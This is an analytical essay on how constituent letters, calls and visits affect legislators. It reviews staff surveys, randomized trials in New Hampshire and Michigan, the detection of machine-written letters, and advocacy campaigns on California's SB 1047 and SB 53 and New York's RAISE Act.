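Staffers did not rate similar letters as less representative of the district, although those interviewed dismissed form email as unrepresentative. Staffers may discount copied messages because copying takes little effort, which suggests that the sender doesn't care much.

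Messages also often leave out what staff say they most want. In the 2015 survey, 91% said information about a bill's effect on the district would be helpful, but only 9% often received it. For personal stories, the figures were 79% and 18%. Showing a local effect is especially hard for AI-risk campaigns, because a catastrophe that threatened everyone would have no special connection to one district. A constituent can still make a local connection, for example by describing what a cyberattack did to the hospital where she works.

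### Whom staff notice and whom they ask

Constituent contact can also change which people a legislator thinks a bill affects. The political scientist Kristina Miler interviewed a random sample of more than 80 House members and senior staff and asked which constituents had an interest in particular issues. Respondents named fewer than a third of the relevant groups in their districts.

Contact was the most consistent predictor of which groups legislators' offices named. If doctors called roughly once a month about healthcare and hospital administrators never did, the legislator was three times as likely to think of the doctors. Mail, phone calls and visits all helped, but on prominent issues calls and visits helped more than mail.

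Frequent contact may not fully explain why legislators notice some groups more than others. Doctors may call more often because they are well organized, and legislators might notice a well-organized group even without the calls. Miler also found that legislators were more likely to take part in committee hearings on behalf of constituents they had in mind. This is a more specific effect than staff usually describe when they say that constituents have "influence".

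On many bills, staff receive no messages, so they call people themselves, a practice that *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* calls "provoked petitioning". They look for "stakeholders", people who would gain or lose from the bill, and ask whether they have heard of it, how much it matters to them and whether they have a view. One chief of staff described stakeholders as people "actually living under the law".

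If stakeholders are the people who would live under a law, the stakeholders in an AI-risk bill are mostly AI companies. Only a few large developers would have to write safety plans and report incidents, so a staffer looking for stakeholders would find those companies and their trade associations first. The bill would protect the general public, which has no single office for staff to call. An advocate can partly correct this by introducing staff to local people with a specific stake, such as a hospital's security chief or a biologist who handles dangerous pathogens.

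Staffers' search for stakeholders also helps explain why organized groups often matter more than constituent mail. Staffers said they usually tell the member which groups support and oppose a bill, and that over the years they return to people they trust. A campaign that sends 5,000 emails in one week and then stops does not build that trust.

### How AI-risk groups produce messages

The simplest tool is a form that finds a person's legislator and fills in a message. ControlAI offers one for writing to MPs in support of a ban on superintelligence. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, PauseAI has an email builder, and the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers a prewritten letter or space to write one. *Writing Your Representatives* also notes that the form letters from the book's website and ControlAI raised concern about AI without naming a bill.

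A letter about AI that doesn't name a bill is hard to use in the office system. A staffer can file it under AI, but the member can't tell from it whether the sender wants her to vote for or against the FRONTIER Act. Offices can count messages that name a bill, but a campaign asking legislators to write a new one has no bill number to cite.

5 Calls, a nonprofit that helps people phone Congress, provides a script in *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, with blanks for the caller's name, city and ZIP code. It asks callers to choose one to three of six requests, and to leave a full street address on voicemail so that staff will count the call.

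Two of the six requests name specific bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The others include oversight of data centers' use of land and water, a dedicated committee on AI, and hearings on systems that escaped their safeguards. The choice lets callers say what they care about, but it can also divide their calls among several topics. If 60 people called one office and each picked a request at random, each request would get about ten calls, and staff might file the data center calls under energy.

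Advocacy groups rarely say how many messages their tools produce. 5 Calls publishes no count beside its AI script, and ControlAI's UK page gives no total for its contact form. Legislators' offices don't publish how many messages they receive either. In Good Authority's *Does Constituent Contact Matter?* (2013), a political scientist said that he and a colleague could recall no study relating the volume of contact to votes, because only members of Congress had the data. Without those records, nobody outside an office can tell whether it gets more mail about AI than about healthcare, or hardly any about AI.

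FiscalNote's *Beyond the Send* (2026) reports that advocacy groups using the company's tools sent supporters 15% more email and 42% more text messages in 2025 than in 2024, but that a smaller share of recipients took action. FiscalNote sells advocacy software and was advertising a webinar on how to reverse the decline. The figures cover all subjects, not just AI, and count messages to supporters rather than to Congress. They suggest that appeals are growing faster than people's willingness to answer them.

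Training volunteers to meet staff takes more work. ControlAI runs local Citizens Chapters, and Torchbearer Community and PauseAI US also prepare supporters for meetings. The best evidence on such training comes from a program that the Congressional Management Foundation and Feeding America, a network of food banks, ran in 2015 and 2016. They gave 44 food bank representatives more than 40 hours of training over four months, followed by meetings on Capitol Hill.

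Of the staff who met these trainees, 97% called them "very prepared", compared with 12% who said the same of a typical constituent. Most staff said the trainees had made a specific request and shown how a policy affected the district. But the trainees were food bank representatives who had joined the program, not randomly chosen constituents, and some would have prepared well without it. The surveys did not test whether any member changed position.

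In the 2015 survey, 76% of staff wanted groups to send material before meetings more often, since staff usually do their research and write the member's memo beforehand. A few days before a meeting, an AI-risk volunteer could send one page with the bill number, the request and a local example, instead of leaving a long report at the end.

### Letters written by machines

Legislators' offices have treated a personal letter as a sign of effort, but chatbots have made that sign much less reliable. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested this in a 2020 experiment, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, taxes and education, then trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on those letters and had it write more.

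In one experiment, researchers sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, choosing at random between human-written and machine-written letters. Legislators answered the human-written letters only about two percentage points more often. Reply rates were virtually identical on gun control and health policy. On education, the machine-written letters got slightly more replies, but the difference was not statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the machine-written letters got replies about four percentage points less often.

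The experiment was large enough to measure the small gap in reply rates fairly precisely. If a fifth of the emails got a reply, the margin of error on the difference would be about one percentage point. Legislators probably did treat the two kinds of email slightly differently, but not enough to stop a machine-written campaign from getting replies.

A reply does not show that a legislator was fooled, however. Kreps and Kriner did not ask legislators to identify the machine-written letters. A legislator could have suspected a letter and answered to be polite, or sent a standard reply without reading closely. The Hill's *Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds* therefore goes a little further than the evidence. The replies show that offices did not filter the letters out, and a congressional office that files such letters would add them to its tally.

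Some letters contained mistakes that showed AI had written them. One began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." Kreps and Kriner also advised offices to look for missing details about the district. Neither clue helps much now, because today's models rarely mismatch a name and gender and can easily name a local school.

Mass false comments predate chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on changing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. A campaign against the rules generated more than 8 million of them, and one college student who supported the rules generated 7 million with a script, so two sources produced roughly 70% of the total. Investigators could spot the manipulation because only 6% of the comments were unique, but a language model could now word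 each one differently.

Software that detects machine-written text would not help offices much. Kreps and Kriner cite detectors that are close to 90% accurate. Suppose an office receives 1,000 emails, 50 of them machine-written, and its detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 45 of the machine-written emails but also flag 95 that people wrote. About two thirds of the flagged emails would be from real constituents.

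A legislator's office needs to know whether a real resident chose to send a message, and even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not establish that. A constituent who uses a chatbot to polish her letter about AI safety, perhaps because she is less confident in English, still holds the opinion she sends, and a fraudster can type a false letter without AI. The usual address check is not enough either, because anyone with a list of local names and addresses could pass it.

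Offices could use stronger checks, but each has drawbacks. Asking senders to confirm by email would expose invented senders but lose some real ones. Staff could also phone a sample of people who wrote about a bill and ask whether they remember doing so. Ten calls could reveal a fraud in which most names were false, but a staffer would have to make them for every suspicious campaign. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators should rely more on district polls and town halls, but most offices in the 2017 interviews rarely polled constituents on particular issues, and one chief of staff said his office lacked the money.

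Visits are the hardest form of contact to fake, so machine-written mail may make them even more valuable. That shift would help organized groups that can bring people to a meeting and hurt constituents who work long hours, live far from the office or cannot easily travel. In Neblo's survey, more than 47% of people who had not contacted their representative considered doing so too difficult or time-consuming.

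## What constituent contact does to votes

A legislator who votes for a bill after getting fifty emails in favor of it might have voted for it anyway. Comparing legislators who got many emails with those who got few doesn't show whether the emails changed votes, because people don't choose at random whom to write to or when.

People prefer to contact politicians of their own party. Broockman and Ryan (2016), in *Preaching to the Choir*, surveyed residents of states with one senator from each party and found that they were more interested in contacting the senator from their own party. When an interest group asked people in such states to sign a petition or call a senator's office, they were also more likely to do it if the senator shared their party. The researchers also compared House districts that a party had barely won with districts it had barely lost, where residents should be much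 alike. People were less likely to say they had contacted their representative if a party other than their own had narrowly won.

This habit alone could produce a misleading correlation between mail and votes. If mostly Democrats write in support of an AI-risk bill, most of their messages will go to Democratic legislators, many of whom already support it. The legislators who receive the most favorable mail would then be the most likely to vote for the bill, even if the mail had no influence on them.

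People also write when a bill is about to get a vote, often because a campaign group has alerted them. In *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying*, Smith (2015), a former state senator, used the correspondence of six Missouri legislators to relate the messages about a bill to its chances of passing. Smith estimated that a bill had an 82% chance of passing with no opposing messages and a 75% chance with one, and was almost certain to fail with 17. Campaign donations made no difference.

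A single letter is unlikely to cut a bill's chances by seven points. A bill that provokes a letter of complaint probably has other opponents, and they may be the ones who stop it. Smith's percentages also depend heavily on his model's assumptions about the rest of the bill. He estimated an 18% chance of passing for a bill with no supporting messages and an 82% chance for one with no opposing messages, so both estimates would apply to a bill that nobody wrote about.

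A researcher can avoid these problems by choosing at random which legislators a campaign contacts. Contacted and uncontacted legislators should then differ in party, ideology and timing only by chance.

### Emails about smoking in New Hampshire

Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, ran an experiment during a campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire. He explains in *Want tougher gun laws?* that he worked with the American Cancer Society and chose at random which legislators its email campaign would target. The emails came from real constituents.

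*Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020), a review for campaigners by the head of an education advocacy group, reports that the experiment covered 120 legislators and that the campaign used its email software to direct supporters' messages only to those in the treatment group. Magee refers to New Hampshire's 120 legislators, but the legislature has 424 members, so the experiment covered a little over a quarter of them.

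*Writing Your Representatives* reports that each targeted legislator received only about three emails. Bergan (2023), in *Contacting your legislator?*, reports that the emails raised support on the critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. Magee counts two critical votes.

If Bergan targeted half of the 120 legislators, the campaign won about 12 extra votes on each occasion with some 180 emails, or three emails each. So few emails may have had such a large effect because the state's districts are small, and three emails may be more than a representative gets on most bills.

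The bill's history shows that how much a few votes matter can vary widely. The state Senate defeated smoke-free legislation 12 to 11 in 2006, then passed it 17 to 7 in 2007, and the House passed it 224 to 117, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Hampshire’s Smoke-Free Law is Historic Step for Health* (2007). One senator could have reversed the 2006 result, while opponents in the House a year later would have needed to win over 54 of the bill's supporters.

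Elections also accounted for half of the six votes the bill gained in the Senate, because voters replaced three senators who had opposed it with three who supported it between 2006 and 2007.

### Calls about bullying in Michigan

In 2011 Bergan and Cole ran a similar experiment on all 148 members of the Michigan legislature, reported in *Call Your Legislator* (2015). They worked with a health nonprofit that supported a bill requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. The bill was named after Matt Epling, a teenager who killed himself after older students assaulted him.

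Bergan and Cole sorted legislators by chamber, party, sponsorship of the bill, education committee membership, past vote on bullying and the Republican share of the vote in their district. They then randomly assigned each one to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. The sorting made it less likely that one group would contain more natural supporters by chance, and Bergan and Cole later found no significant differences between the groups.

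A political consulting firm arranged the calls:

1. It phoned people in a targeted legislator's district and told them about Matt Epling's death and the bill.
2. It asked whether they would urge their legislator to vote yes.
3. It connected anyone who agreed straight to the legislator's office, free of charge.

Many callers had therefore probably first heard of the bill a minute or two earlier, from a one-sided script. They knew about as much as poll respondents who hear a description of a bill before being asked about it. The legislators' offices had no obvious way to know this and may have taken the calls as a sign that residents were following the issue.

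Bergan later wrote that targeted legislators were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill on final passage. The number of calls made no detectable difference. The effect was slightly weaker in the group with 65 calls than in the others, though chance could easily explain that.

Bergan and Cole counted only final votes, so a legislator who disliked a bill and voted for amendments to weaken it would still count as a supporter if they voted yes at the end. This matters for AI bills because California's legislators substantially weakened SB 1047 before passing it.

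### Who actually received the messages

Neither estimate is exactly the effect of receiving a message. Bergan and Cole compared the groups as originally assigned, whether or not the calls went as planned. An early version of their abstract, quoted in Washington Monthly, described the effect of "being contacted by constituents". The published abstract uses the more accurate phrase "being targeted".

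If many targeted legislators had heard from nobody, the effect on those who were contacted would be much larger than the average effect across all targets. If a campaign targets 100 legislators and only 80 get a message, the other 20 behave as if there had been no campaign. An average effect of 20 points across all 100 would then mean an effect of 20 / 0.8, or 25 points, on the 80 who got a message.

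In Michigan the correction is probably small, because the actual numbers of calls differed only slightly from the targets. It could be larger in New Hampshire, where the campaign could only ask supporters to write, so an average of three emails could include legislators who received ten and others who received none. The effect of targeting is still the more useful figure for a campaign deciding what to spend, because the campaign also pays for its failed attempts.

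Legislators in the Michigan control group may have heard from the campaign in other ways, since some coalition members lobbied directly and the health nonprofit asked its members to encourage young people to contact officials. But the nonprofit did little else on the bill, so the calls were a large part of what legislators heard.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Bergan's summaries and the abstract of the Michigan study give the effects without confidence intervals, but simple arithmetic gives their rough width. *Writing Your Representatives* describes both results as statistically significant, which by the usual standard means that the 95% interval excludes zero. An interval centered on 12 must therefore lie between zero and 24.

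| | New Hampshire | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | Smoke-free workplaces | Anti-bullying policies in schools |
| Legislators in the experiment | 120 | 148 |
| Contact for each targeted legislator | About 3 emails | 22, 33 or 65 calls |
| Votes counted | Two critical votes | Final passage |
| Estimated effect | 20 points | 11 to 12 points |
| Widest 95% interval if significant | Just above 0 to just below 40 | Just above 0 to just below 24 |
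| Source | Bergan; Magee; *Writing Your Representatives* | Bergan and Cole; Bergan |

The true intervals may be narrower than this, but probably not by much. A plain comparison of two groups of 60 legislators has a margin of error of up to 18 points, which would put the New Hampshire effect between 2 and 38 points. For two groups of 74 in Michigan, the margin would be 16 points if members were evenly divided on the bill, and about 12 if 85% of them supported it. Bergan and Cole could reduce the margin by accounting for party, ideology and other characteristics, but the low end of their interval is still likely to be close to zero.

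The same problem affects the finding that more calls did not help. If Bergan and Cole divided legislators equally, each group had 37 members. Even with 85% support for the bill, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of that size is about 16 points. The experiment was too small to show whether tripling the calls has no effect or adds ten points.

Bergan suggests that a handful of calls is enough to influence legislators' votes because they seldom hear from constituents on most issues. This agrees with the survey in which congressional staff gave 200 imagined letters little more weight than 20. But the Michigan experiment didn't test targets of one or five calls, so the smallest number that works is unknown.

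Bergan and Cole also tested whether the calls worked better on some legislators than others, using ten characteristics such as party, gender and the closeness of the last election. Only the difference by party was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. If the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

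### What other studies add

*Writing Your Representatives* counts two randomized trials of messaging campaigns aimed at legislators, the ones in New Hampshire and Michigan. Magee counts four experiments on grassroots lobbying, but the other two tested local organizing to reduce alcohol sales to young people. In Minnesota and Wisconsin, organizers held 1,518 one-on-one meetings over two and a half years and changed what police, alcohol sellers and event sponsors did. A later trial in the Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma reduced sales to young-looking buyers. These results are encouraging for patient local organizing, but neither trial measured how legislators voted.

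Researchers have studied whether officials answer their mail far more than whether contact changes their votes. *How Responsive Are Political Elites?* combines 41 experiments on officials' responses to requests, all from before March 2016. Thirty-three were in the United States, and the rest were in China, Germany, South Africa and the European Union. An official can answer politely and still vote the other way, so these experiments do little to show whether the New Hampshire result would hold in another country.

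In Britain, an email campaign encouraged MPs to rebel against their own party to protect the government's aid budget, but it failed. *The 0.7 campaign appears higher impact than we expected* estimates that the campaign was still roughly as cost-effective as the "gold standard" used by the charity evaluator SoGive. A losing campaign can be worth its cost if it had a reasonable chance of winning. But evaluators have to estimate that chance without an experiment, and their conclusion about cost-effectiveness depends almost entirely on that estimate.

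By contrast, *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey of state legislators in which the volume of messages had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. The paper proposes that because email has made it so easy to send more messages, legislators now learn little from how many they receive and rely instead on whether they trust the source.

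This seems to conflict with the New Hampshire result, where emails influenced votes on a state smoking bill. Both results could be right if the first few messages inform a legislator and later ones only annoy her. Bergan's New Hampshire experiment is the better evidence of the effect of messages, because he recorded votes on a real bill. But he ran it in the 2000s, long before chatbots could write the messages.

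Legislators also discount people who disagree with them. Bergan describes two surveys in which Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes showed state and local officials a letter for or against a controversial policy. Officials rated writers who disagreed with them as less knowledgeable. Bergan and two colleagues ran a similar study with an imaginary email about the minimum wage. Local officials rated writers who disagreed with them lower on all five measures, including sincerity and whether the message looked like a form letter.

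In some versions of the email, the writer summarized and cited a study. Officials who received these versions were more likely to think the writer understood the issue, and they did not rate the writer as less sincere. Claiming only to have "read a lot about" the subject worked less well. A constituent writing about an AI bill could cite a published test of an AI model, though the survey measured officials' opinions of the writer, not their votes.

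Who delivers the information matters in other experiments too. *Limits of Lobbying* reports that in the four trials where lobbyists failed to persuade state legislators, the same policy expertise had an influence when a legislative staffer provided it. Constituents offer a different kind of information, because they can show a legislator how her voters feel. That fits the New Mexico experiment, in which legislators who received polls of their districts voted more in line with district opinion.

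### Turning points into votes

Suppose 20 members of an 80-seat chamber, the size of California's State Assembly, are undecided about an AI-risk bill, and a campaign gets constituents to contact all of them. If contact makes each member 12 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the campaign can expect 2.4 extra votes (20 × 0.12). If the effect is one point, near the low end of the Michigan interval, it can expect 0.2, or about one extra vote for every five such campaigns.

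Those votes change the result only if the bill would otherwise have fallen slightly short. A bill needs 41 votes in an 80-seat chamber. The table shows its chances of passing, assuming each undecided member decides independently and has a 50% chance of voting yes without the campaign.

| Members certain to vote yes | Undecided votes needed | Chance of passing, no campaign | With a 1-point effect | With a 12-point effect |
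|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 14 of 20 | 6% | 7% | 31% |
| 30 | 11 of 20 | 41% | 45% | 81% |
| 35 | 6 of 20 | 98% | 98% | Over 99% |

If the campaign's effect is 12 points, it nearly doubles the chance of passing a bill with 30 certain supporters but adds almost nothing to the chance of passing one with 35. If the effect is one point, the campaign makes little difference in any of the three cases. Campaigns should therefore look for chambers where the count is close, which requires a reliable count.

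Undecided legislators often wait for a party leader or a respected colleague and then vote together rather than deciding independently. Clear wins and clear losses are therefore more likely than the table implies, and a few extra votes change the outcome less often.

On the other hand, 12 points may understate the effect on undecided members. Bergan and Cole averaged the effect over all the legislators they targeted, including some who would have voted the same way anyway. If only half of them were open to persuasion, the effect on that half was 24 points, and contacting 20 undecided members would yield 4.8 extra votes.

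### From school bullying to AI-risk bills

The Michigan bill was easy to support. It got little news coverage, and the parties had not taken clear positions on it. At least one conservative Christian group opposed it, and some Republicans saw it as a way to promote gay rights, but the researchers mention no industry opposition. Earlier in the year, the state senate had passed a version that critics attacked for exempting some behavior, which may have pressured senators to back the new one. Bergan expects constituent contact to have smaller effects on more publicized and polarizing issues.

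A state AI bill, such as one on incident reporting, may reach the floor of a small legislature before most members have thought about it, with no party line and no advertising. The results from New Hampshire and Michigan probably transfer best to such bills. These bills can quickly become contested, as Utah's HB 286 did when the White House attacked it after a committee had approved it without dissent.

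Constituent calls face a much harder test when well-funded companies oppose a bill. The companies can hire the same kind of consulting firm to connect their own callers to legislators, and neither experiment tested what happens when a legislator hears from both sides. After Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a legislator might also reasonably fear similar advertising more than she values 22 calls.

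Members of Congress usually represent far more people than state legislators do. As a share of constituents, three emails to a New Hampshire representative with 3,000 constituents are equivalent to 760 emails to a US House member with 760,000. In the Michigan experiment, 22 calls to a state House member, who represents about 91,000 people, are equivalent to about 180 calls to a US House member. Either number would be noticeable in an office that receives perhaps 3,000 messages a week on all subjects, but nobody knows whether legislators respond to the share of their constituents who contact them, the number who do, or simply whether anyone does. Members of Congress are also more likely to have a party position to follow.

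A floor vote may not decide a bill's fate. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Extra votes would have helped only if both chambers had reached the two-thirds needed to override him, which is 54 votes in the Assembly rather than the 41 needed to pass a bill. Constituents can call a governor too, but a state has only one, so researchers can't compare governors who get calls with a control group in the same state. The evidence from legislators' votes does not show whether calls affect vetoes, or negotiations like the one in which Governor Hochul rewrote New York's RAISE Act.

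### What a changed vote might cost

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two experiments to estimate the cost of changing the outcome of a vote. Its model multiplies how much each message shifts the vote by the number of legislators and by the chance that each one-point shift changes the outcome. The author estimated that chance from congressional records and, to be cautious, assumed smaller effects than the experiments found.

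| Legislature | Messages needed (median) | Cost (median) | 90% range for cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,000 | $440,000 | $31,000 to $3.8 million |
| California | Not given | $3.1 million | $220,000 to $27 million |
| US Congress | 2.2 million | $58 million | $4 million to $500 million |

Each message costs about $26, mainly for the time volunteers spend writing. The author warns that nobody can buy a law this way, because the model applies only to campaigns of ordinary size. Under the model, for example, 19,000 messages would have a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress.

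The author scaled the state results to Congress by population, then doubled them because Congress gets more attention. The United States has about 34 times as many people as Michigan, so applying this method to the Michigan figure gives roughly 1.2 million messages. That is about half the published number, so the model must include some further adjustment. The gap is small compared with the model's uncertainty, which spans a factor of more than 100.

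The weakest assumption is that messages shift votes on close, contested bills about as much as on the bills in the experiments. Suppose calls shift the vote by ten points on uncontroversial bills, which pass easily anyway, and not at all on contested ones, where members have already taken sides. If the two kinds are equally common, the average shift is five points, which would be enough to change the result of some contested votes. A model that multiplies the averages would predict that calls change some outcomes, although they change none. Even if calls on a contested federal AI bill were a tenth as effective as the model assumes, the cost would rise to $580 million.

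The model also doesn't cover how a campaign would find so many writers. Magee describes an experiment in which Hahrie Han, a political scientist, emailed 3,750 members of a healthcare group to ask them to sign a pledge. Only 3.7% signed after a standard appeal, compared with 11% when the email quoted back something the member had told the group. At those rates, getting 17,000 messages would require a list of about 460,000 people with the standard appeal, or 155,000 with the personal one. Writing to a legislator takes more effort than signing a pledge, so the list would have to be longer still.

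AI-risk groups may find this especially hard because their case rests on a threat. In another experiment in Magee's review, Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed about 100,000 people on behalf of a climate group. Adding a paragraph on how climate change threatened the reader's health or food made people more concerned, but 13% to 15% fewer signed a petition. Warnings about AI might not have the same effect, and a campaign could check by sending its own email with and without one.

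The author would pay $58 million for a federal version of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and would rather spend $30 million on that than on more research into making AI safe. The post doesn't estimate what the research would achieve, so this preference is a judgment about priorities, not a result of the model. In *Epistemic Spot Check*, a post about donating to a political candidate, the same author concedes that a complete estimate would need to include not only the cost of winning an election but also how the winner affects which AI laws pass and how much those laws reduce the risk of extinction. The estimate for a messaging campaign likewise leaves out how much safer a law like SB 53 would make people.

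## Campaigns on four AI bills compared

The smoking and bullying experiments tested a single tactic and measured its effect on floor votes. Campaigns on AI bills combine letters, polls, lobbyists, petitions and private negotiation, and a governor decides the outcome of some of them. Supporters of AI-risk bills have run four large campaigns since 2024. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but its narrower successor, SB 53, became law. New York enacted the RAISE Act after its governor rewrote it. Opponents of preemption have so far kept Congress from overriding state AI laws.

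### SB 1047 in California, 2024

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, which relies on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, traces the idea to conversations about AI risk, including at salons Wiener attended in San Francisco. The bill also reflected a deal among its three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice wanted rules against catastrophic harm, while Economic Security Project Action wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and startups. The bill included both. Even the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, commended CalCompute, according to an April 2024 Senate committee analysis.

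That analysis listed 41 organizations in favor, including the sponsors, and nine against. Most of the supporters were AI safety groups and small technology firms, but they also included a group of ironworkers' unions. By the end of August, more than 150 organizations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. These tallies count a two-person startup the same as Google, so they are a better measure of how well each side recruited signatures than of how much support it had.

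The supporters' coalition also widened. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduces the sponsors' list of supporters, which includes the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, more than 70 academic researchers and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies.

Opponents wrote to legislators first. Local News Matters reported that Google warned the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta wrote that it would deter innovation. The startup accelerator Y Combinator organized a letter from more than 130 founders. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Nobody has published how many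 people sent Andreessen Horowitz's letter. Campaigners for AI-risk bills also use form letters.

Several of the opponents' claims were wrong or exaggerated. Y Combinator claimed in a letter that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The claim was based on a clause requiring developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, as Brookings explains, so an honest mistake would not have qualified.

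The claim about startups had slightly more basis. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill covered companies that fine-tune, or adapt, an existing model, however much they spent. In the June text, the $100 million threshold applied only to training a new model. The bill covered a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 computing operations, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million, far more than most startups could afford. Legislators later added a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

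Critics had a stronger case against the shutdown requirement. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would destroy open-source AI, because developers cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded. One clause of the June text limited the duty to copies that a developer controlled, but another did not. Legislators fixed the wording in August.

The committee staff sided with the supporters. In their analysis, they called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and told open-source developers that they could "rest easy". The committee also strengthened the bill in June by adding outside audits and removing an exemption. In August, legislators weakened it by replacing the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care", dropping the perjury clause and abandoning the planned Frontier Model Division. They also limited lawsuits by the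 attorney general, as Anthropic had asked. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", while OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

Opposition in the Senate grew despite the concessions. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, with seven senators not voting, according to The American Prospect, and approved the amended version 29 to 9 in August, according to Astral Codex Ten. Yes votes fell by only three while no votes rose by eight, so most of the new opponents had probably not voted in May.

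In the Assembly, the bill got the 41 votes it needed on the first roll call, and more members added their votes later in the day. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 yes votes, and Astral Codex Ten gives 49. The bill had enough votes in the Senate to override a veto but was five or six short in the Assembly. The shortfall hardly mattered, because California's legislature has not overridden a governor since 1979.

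Opponents had already turned to the governor. On August 15, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi criticized it the next day. Both cited Li, whose startup had received funding from Andreessen Horowitz. The American Prospect calculated that Lofgren and two other signers had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software firms that belonged to groups opposing the bill, or from those firms' employees. The donors may have given because the members already agreed with the industry, or simply because they represent Silicon Valley. Andreessen Horowitz also hired a lobbyist who was a friend of Newsom's, and Y Combinator hired its first lobbyist in the state.

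Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten replied that nobody in the debate had asked for a stricter bill. Newsom also stressed that most of the world's leading AI companies are in California (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

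Participants disagree about why Newsom vetoed the bill. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, had predicted a veto because Newsom considered the technology industry a "crown jewel" of the state's economy. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, thought venture capitalists had mobilized a network of AI companies against it. Astral Codex Ten's sources blamed wealthy donors, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a newsletter that celebrated the veto, credited the experts, engineers and activists who had argued against the bill. Supporters of the bill blamed money and opponents credited persuasion, which one would expect whatever the real cause.

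### SB 53 in California, 2025

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would take advice on AI rules from a group of experts that included Li. The group turned out to matter, although Astral Codex Ten had dismissed the announcement as political cover. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents, but did not endorse a bill.

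Wiener had started again in January with a short bill, SB 53, that protected whistleblowers and revived CalCompute. In July, after the report appeared, he added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, which had both sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, joined by a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who had written the joint poll with AIPI, had suggested a similar approach after the veto, advising supporters to split the bill into smaller questions, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency.

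SB 53 left out the parts of SB 1047 that companies had fought hardest. It did not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it let the attorney general sue a developer only for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules, not for a catastrophe caused by a model. In September legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits.

Some companies changed their position, though to different degrees:

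- Anthropic, which had come just short of endorsing SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 on September 8, before the final votes. It said it would prefer a federal law but that AI progress would not wait for Washington.
- OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European commitments as complying with state rules. After he signed the bill, it welcomed the law's provisions for aligning with federal standards.
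- Meta, another opponent in 2024, called the signed law a positive step.

Trade groups including the Chamber of Progress and TechNet remained opposed, and Andreessen Horowitz still objected to states setting such rules. The legislature passed SB 53 in mid-September, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

Newsom said the law showed that a state could protect its residents while its AI industry kept growing. Wiener credited the governor's expert group. Both had reasons to describe it that way: Newsom needed to explain why he had signed only one of Wiener's two bills, and Wiener needed his signature on future ones. But the timing and content of the bill's main additions support Wiener's account, since they came within weeks of the expert group's report and matched its recommendations. It is harder to tell whether the report persuaded Newsom or only gave him a respectable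 reason to accept a bill that companies could tolerate.

### New York's RAISE Act, 2025

Two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the RAISE Act. The legislature passed it by large majorities in June 2025, but Governor Hochul did not act on it until December. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes the following year, so the two sides negotiate further changes between passage and signature, without public hearings or recorded votes.

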